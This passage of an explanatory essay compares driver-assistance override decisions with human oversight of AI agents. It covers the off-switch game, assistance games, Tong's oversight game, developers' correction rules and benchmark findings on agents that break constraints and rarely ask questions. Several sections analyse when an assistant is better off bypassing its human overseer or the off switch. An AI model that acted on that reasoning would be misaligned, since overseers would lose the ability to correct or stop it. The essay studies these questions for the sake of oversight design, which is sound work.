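Drivers also need to know what a system will do. In a third experiment, 42 people drove one session without the adaptive system, then three weekly sessions with it. With only a short written description of the system, they had 67 per cent fewer crashes than without it. After more instruction and practice, they had none. They also became more familiar with the hazards, which may explain part of the improvement.

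### Weighing the costs of each error

A designer who can estimate how often each side is right can choose the action with the lower expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the human is right in a particular conflict. Suppose that overriding a human who is right costs 5, perhaps because the driver misses a chance to overtake, and that yielding to one who is wrong costs 100, because the car hits a motorcycle. The expected costs are

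cost of overriding = 5 × p

cost of yielding = 100 × (1 − p)

Yielding is better only when *p*, the probability that the driver is right, exceeds 100/105, or about 0.95. The machine should therefore override a driver who is right nine times out of ten, even though most of these overrides will be mistaken.

The result depends heavily on how much harm each error does. When the software in the emergency experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues swerved into oncoming traffic, overriding the driver was at least as dangerous as yielding. If both errors carry a loss of 100, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the machine should yield to any driver who is more likely than not to be right. A single threshold would therefore be wrong for many of a car's interventions.

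The probability must also refer to cases in which the two sides disagree, not to driving in general. If a driver judges 99 per cent of situations correctly, the software judges 95 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent, then only the driver is right in 4.95 per cent of situations and only the software in 0.95 per cent. The driver is therefore right in 84 per cent of disagreements. The software should still prevail if wrongly following it does 5 units of harm and wrongly following the driver does 100, even though the driver makes only a fifth as many errors.

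Often there is a third option, which is to slow down and wait. If this leads to a loss of 2 whoever is right, it is the best choice whenever *p* is between 0.4 and 0.98. That range covers most conflicts in which either side has serious doubts. Slowing down does not help when the vehicle cannot do it in time or when doing it is dangerous.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, by Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), applies the same reasoning to the choice of who should detect failures in the first place. Their criterion uses the rates at which human and automation miss failures and raise false alarms, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and how common failures are. For example, suppose a human misses 10 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of normal cases, while the automation has a rate of 1 per cent for both. With a cost of 100 for a miss and 5 for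 a false alarm, the expected costs per 1,000 cases are:

| How common failures are | Human | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 cases | 15 | 51 |
| 1 in 100 cases | 105 | 60 |

When failures are rare, the human is the better choice because the automation raises so many false alarms, even though the human misses ten times as many failures as the automation does. The automation becomes the better choice once failures occur in more than about 1 in 200 cases.

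Inagaki and Sheridan use probabilities to compare a warning with direct action by the machine. If a driver has not reacted to a car braking ahead, a warning prevents an accident only if three things go right:

chance of prevention = P(the system detects the danger) × P(it detects that the driver has not braked) × P(the driver responds to the warning in time)

Automatic braking removes the third factor. With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.7 for the three factors, the warning prevents 65 per cent of accidents and automatic braking prevents 93 per cent. Similarly, hard protection against a dangerous lane change always prevents at least as many accidents as soft protection, which the driver may overpower. But if the system detects a danger that does not exist, a warning only annoys the driver, while automatic braking slows the car suddenly and the car behind may run into it.

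These calculations suit information-gathering conflicts, where one side can be wrong about a fact. They do not settle an intention conflict such as the one over the cardboard box. There the two sides disagree about how bad each outcome would be, so *p* has no clear meaning. Whoever chooses the values 5 and 100 has already decided how much the operator's aim counts, although using a formula makes that decision look neutral.

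### Responsibility and consent

One side may be given authority for reasons other than preventing the most accidents. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, as Inagaki and Sheridan quote it, requires that every driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". If this means that the human must always be in control, a machine may warn the driver but must not act on its own. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that this principle is too strict, because drivers sometimes fail to do what is necessary or do something dangerous, and the machine must then be able to take authority without being asked.

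They also point out that it may be unwise to blame someone for an accident merely for having formal authority if they had too little time to use it. The same argument limits what machines should do. Some of Alzamili's drivers could see the car ahead stopping but could not steer away while the system had disconnected the wheel. It would be unfair to hold a driver responsible for a crash in that situation. A designer who takes away the driver's ability to steer must therefore accept some of the responsibility that normally goes with it.

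People also object more to some interventions than to others. Inagaki and Sheridan report simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai in which the computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver. Drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection, which stopped them from changing lanes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suspect that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

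A blocked lane change is usually an information conflict under the pooling test, since hardly anyone would still want to change lanes after noticing the other car. It may nevertheless feel to the driver like a conflict of intentions. Drivers might therefore accept such an intervention more readily if the system showed them the hazard at once, but the experiments did not test this.

Consent matters in practice because people can often switch off a system they dislike. Oh and colleagues note that some drivers switch off lane-keeping systems that make the car bounce between the markings, even though these systems reduce lane departures. A weaker system can therefore prevent more accidents if fewer drivers switch it off. To take invented figures, if hard protection prevented 95 per cent of a certain type of accident but 40 per cent of drivers switched it off, it would prevent 57 per cent overall.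 Soft protection that prevented 80 per cent, and that only 10 per cent of drivers switched off, would prevent 72 per cent.

Consent counts for more morally when the person who insists on getting their way also bears the risk. A wheelchair user who wants to cross rough ground mainly endangers themselves, and can reasonably claim the right to decide. A driver who insists on changing lanes endangers the motorcyclist in the next lane, who has not agreed to rely on the driver's judgement. People can also agree in advance to let a machine resist them. A surgeon who approves the boundary in a surgical plan has agreed that the robot arm should hold the cutter back if their hand slips.

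Agreeing in advance is particularly useful for intention conflicts, because better sensors cannot resolve them. Whoever runs the building can decide beforehand whether operators may use the rover to push boxes. If the rule against contact exists only to prevent damage, the operator could have a button that suspends it. If the rule exists to stop the rover from carrying contamination between objects, the button should work only with permission from the person responsible for hygiene.

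## What does the distinction mean for human oversight of AI systems?

Language models now work as agents that run commands, edit files and operate other software while a person checks on them from time to time. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and is about to delete an old folder when the user stops it. The stop command looks the same whether the user objects to any deletion without permission, which is an intention conflict, or knows that this folder holds the only copy of last year's payroll, which is an information-gathering conflict.

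The folder survives either way, but what the agent should do next depends on why the user objected. If the user only wanted to protect the payroll data and the agent stops deleting all old files, the disk stays full. If the user objects to all unapproved deletions and the agent only avoids payroll data, it will delete the next folder without approval. When developers use such corrections to train a model, a wrong interpretation can affect everyone who uses it.

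One correction reveals little about the user's reason for it, as an example with invented figures shows. The agent starts with a 10 per cent probability that the user objects to deletions in general. A user with that objection would stop 90 per cent of deletions, while any other user would stop only the 10 per cent that involve a folder they need. By Bayes' rule, one stop raises the probability of a general objection to 50 per cent. A second stop would raise it to 90 per cent, while allowing the second deletion would return it to 10 per cent. The agent could ask the user why they stopped the first deletion instead of experimenting on a second folder.

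### The off-switch game

Much of the theory of correction starts from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot whose only objective is the human's benefit. The robot is considering an action but is uncertain how good it would be for the human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

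For example, the action may be worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the true value and stops only harmful actions, the expected values are

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot should wait for the human's decision, because waiting loses nothing when the action is good and lets the human prevent harm when it is bad. But this depends on the human's decision reflecting the action's value. If the switch had a 50% chance of shutting the robot down at random, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

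People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, then

waiting = 6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Once *e* exceeds 0.4, acting at once is better. This limit falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot puts the probability that the action is good at 95 per cent, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so an error rate above 5 per cent makes the robot bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which it would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch off. But an overconfident robot would also bypass a competent adult.

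Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and excessive uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. They assumed a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and a particular formula for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions as typically unrealistic and shows that the robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

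When the human presses the off switch, the robot learns that the action was probably harmful, but not why. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew the human's preferences exactly would need an off switch, because it might lack a key fact about the world and choose something the human knows to be disastrous. The off switch therefore helps in both kinds of conflict, but the robot cannot tell from it which kind has occurred.

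### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes assistance games as games in which a human and an assistant receive the same reward, which depends on what both of them do and on preferences that only the human knows. Since the assistant gains nothing by working against these preferences, it has a reason to learn them from the human's behaviour.

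*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version in which the human and robot take turns, and the robot updates its estimate of the goal after each human move. As with other forms of intent inference, the estimate is only as accurate as the robot's model of how the person chooses actions.

An assistant that treats only the human's preferences as unknown can misread an intervention, just as the robot arm's software mistook a detour around a vase for a change of goal. If the user stopped it before it reached the payroll folder, it would conclude that they value old files more than it had estimated. Designers can have the assistant treat facts about the world as unknown too, but it then has to distinguish between more explanations for what the user did.

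Even with a fixed list of unknowns, these games are hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that a standard learning method failed in MBAG, a game in which an assistant helps to build structures without knowing the plan. The paper instead extends AlphaZero, a program that plans by searching through possible moves, and trains the assistant with a computer model that imitates human players. The assistant's skill therefore depends partly on how well that model matches real people.

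### When the machine has information of its own

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the assistant still have the same goal, the human is still rational, and asking carries no penalty, but each may have information that the other lacks.

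In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has some code for the job and has checked whether it is legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

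| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, they have an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so they refuse. On version 2.0, the average is +2, so they agree. The policy's overall average payoff is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth +3 or −1, an average of 1. A person who knows this policy can infer from the request that the code is modern. They then refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 0, and agree on version 2.0, which is worth +5, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75.

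The best assistant therefore bypasses the person in half of all cases, even though the two have the same goal and the person decides rationally. This is sometimes a mistake, because running legacy code on version 2.0 loses 1, and the person would have refused if they had known the code type. If the assistant could report the code type, it could always wait for the person to decide. The person would run only the two matching combinations, and the average payoff would rise to 2.

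Garber and colleagues prove that one side can make all the decisions if it knows everything relevant that the other knows, or if the other can tell it everything. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a second example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
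| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always waits, and the average is 1. If the person can see the whole number, the best assistant runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, which raises the average to 4/3. The person can then infer from a request that the code is B, and knows to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 1.1. A person who saw only the first digit could not use this signal, because the two versions would look the same.

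A limited channel for messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single possible message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. They leave open whether such cases are common in practice.

Bypassing the person here gives them a better result on average only if the payoff table includes everything they care about. Someone may want to approve every deletion for reasons the table leaves out. An assistant that maximises the listed payoffs would then turn a difference in information into an intention conflict.

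### Does a right to override suffice?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and interpret that output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system, though these powers help only if the overseer has some reason to use them.

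An example by Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how that reason can be missing. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf with a fast, long-reach grasp. Its sensors have detected that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the grasp will probably bring down the stack. The floor operator can't see this. For her, a safe grasp is worth +430 and a hazardous one −840, and she estimates a 30 per cent chance of a hazard:

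expected value of the grasp = 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

The operator would approve the grasp because it looks worthwhile. Asking her takes time, which counts as a loss of 100, and changes nothing if she treats the question as routine. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking, even though its only objective is to benefit her. In Tong's model, the operator can intervene only when the robot asks, but a stop button that was always available would not help. Her estimate would still be +49, so she would have no reason to press it.

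The result changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The operator then knows to stop the grasp when the robot asks. If the robot considers her equally likely to object to the hazard or to be content with the grasp either way, asking adds an average of 96 per proposal. Asking is worthwhile as long as the chance that she would object is above about 12 per cent.

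False alarms can undo this agreement. On Tong's figures, the operator should stop the grasp after a question only if the chance of a hazard is at least 34 per cent. She can therefore tolerate just under two unnecessary questions for every justified one. If 1 in 100 proposals is hazardous, the robot can ask about no more than 2 per cent of the safe ones. If it asks about more, an operator who knows the numbers would do better to ignore its questions, and the robot would have no reason to ask them.

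Over time, the operator may learn to intervene. In the example, 90 per cent of hazardous grasps end in a dropped item or a fallen stack, and safe ones never do, so she will probably learn from the first accident. The robot can also start asking questions before she takes them seriously, even though the first question will fail. Tong shows that this can be better than never asking, but has not worked out the best combination of the two approaches.

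In the model, the robot can only carry out the grasp or ask about it, whereas the robot in the off-switch game can also switch itself off. A real robot that detected a broken bracket could refuse the grasp and report the reason, an obvious remedy that the model leaves out. Tong's example is therefore a weak argument that such accidents are unavoidable, but a good one against relying on the override alone. The operator may well know the robot's general limits, as Article 14 requires, and still not know about this bracket. She cannot start a dispute about a problem she has no reason to suspect, regardless of who should prevail under a rule that weighs the consequences of error.

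### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic writes that its model Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it during the current period of AI development, and should put this above its other ethical commitments. Its reasons are that models may have "mistaken beliefs, flaws in their values, or limited understanding of context". The full January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* likewise attributes most foreseeable failures to causes that include harmful values and limited knowledge.

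Anthropic's reasons therefore cover both kinds of conflict, and Claude does not have to work out which kind it is in before accepting a correction. This is safer than the rule in the off-switch game, under which a robot that is confident enough, rightly or wrongly, bypasses the human. The drawback is that Claude should also accept a correction from someone who has missed something. It can reduce this drawback only if it has a chance to supply the missing fact.

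Claude's constitution requires Claude to make clear where it is not doing its best, but lets it keep its reasons for declining to itself if that seems prudent. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers this a good rule for people too. Under this rule, the user learns that there is a conflict but may not learn its cause. A user who could have corrected a misunderstanding might wrongly conclude that the model objects to the task itself.

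In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) advises its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The advice also covers models that a third party has misled, such as by hiding malicious instructions in a website. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a separate rule for conflicting instructions, a "chain of command" that determines which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users differ.

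This division broadly fits the two kinds of conflict, since a ranking can settle whose aim takes priority and a question can supply a missing fact. But the Model Spec also says agents should fill in details on their own while keeping side effects under control. An agent that asks about every detail breaks this rule, and one that never asks breaks the rule on asking questions, so much depends on when the model considers a question "appropriate".

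### How often agents ask

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when instructions are incomplete. It adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions or compiling a report from log files. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. The study combined five language models with four harnesses, the programs that pass information to a model and carry out its commands. Each combination attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

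The table shows the percentage of runs in which agents finished the task and kept to the constraints of the complete version:

| Instructions | Task finished | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

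A missing goal was usually visible in the result because the agent did not finish. A missing constraint was easier to overlook because agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, although none of the finished runs complied with the constraints. A user who checked only whether the report existed would not have noticed the violations.

By the pooling test, most of these violations were information-gathering conflicts, because the same combinations of model and harness respected the constraints almost every time when the instructions stated them. Someone who only saw the agent open a forbidden file might instead conclude that its goals were wrong. The 4.7 per cent does not measure everyday behaviour, because the researchers deliberately gave the agents tools that could break the rules. It would be unfair to expect an agent to obey a rule it has never received, but it could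 have asked before using a tool that opens protected data.

Agents seldom asked for clarification. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they did so in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs with three harnesses and in 26.6 per cent with the fourth. The harness affected this rate more than the model did, so a developer may be able to make an agent ask more often without retraining the model.

The agents received no answers, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answering by using the results from complete instructions whenever an agent had asked a question. When the goal was missing, the success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. When constraints were missing, it rose from 0 to only 3.2 per cent, because agents rarely asked about them. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that a user's answer would restore everything the instructions had left out.

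*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studied a related failure in software system administration. When given harmless but vague instructions, agents acted on the wrong target or did more than the user intended, and the paper found such violations consistently across models.

A question can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from the instructions and supplied it at a fixed point during the run. They took 84 incomplete tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that also measures how much an agent's performance improves per question. The table gives their results for tasks that involve a range of software tools, as the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds:

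| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal after 70 per cent of the run was no better than never learning it, since most of the work was already based on a wrong assumption. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification in the second half of the run does more harm than good, but in their code repair results, learning a missing constraint after 90 per cent of the run still gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it. Some of the groups were also small, with as few as five combinations of task and model.

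In a separate test, three models could ask a simulated user questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, the first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through the run for GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gulati and colleagues judge this far too late to ask about a missing goal.

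Records of actual use look somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that its programming agent, Claude Code, paused to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, a software vendor's summary of the same study, reports that 32 per cent of human interruptions supplied missing technical context. If so, many corrections in programming concern facts, and a system that treated them all as changes of goal would often be wrong. But the agent's own developer produced the study, and a count of questions does not show how often the agent failed to ask when it should have.

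### Where the comparison with shared control breaks down

A person overseeing an agent usually sets a task and steps in only occasionally, which is supervisory control rather than shared control. An agent can usually wait for an answer, so it can ask questions that would be useless to a driver with one second to react, and these may save hours of work. But a driver feels a wrong turn of the wheel almost immediately, while an agent can take dozens of steps on a false assumption, possibly including sending an email or deleting a folder, before anyone looks.

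Agents also have no equivalent of the jointly held steering wheel. An overseer normally approves an action, rejects it or stops the agent. There is no stiffness K to adjust, and the overseer cannot apply light pressure to signal doubt while the action is under way. Designers can partly make up for this by having the agent show a plan first or work on a copy of the files, but they have to build in these steps for each kind of task.

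An overseer also cannot count on overpowering an agent, as a driver can overpower a suitably weak steering motor. Whether the overseer can stop an agent depends on the agent's permissions and on whether it leaves the means of stopping it intact. This is why the off-switch game gives the agent the option of bypassing the human.

Finally, a lack of intervention is weaker evidence of approval from a user overseeing an AI system than from a driver. A driver who lets the wheel turn has at least felt it move, but a user may not have seen what the system did. The Decoder reports that some form of human oversight accompanied 87 per cent of the actions in simple tasks on Anthropic's programming interface, but only 67 per cent in complex ones, where an overseer is also likely to understand less. Experienced users of Claude Code let more than 90 per cent of its steps pass without intervening. In the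 disk-space example, a second deletion without intervention should lower the probability of a general objection from 50 to 10 per cent only if the user was watching, and the probability should stay at 50 per cent if the user had gone to lunch.
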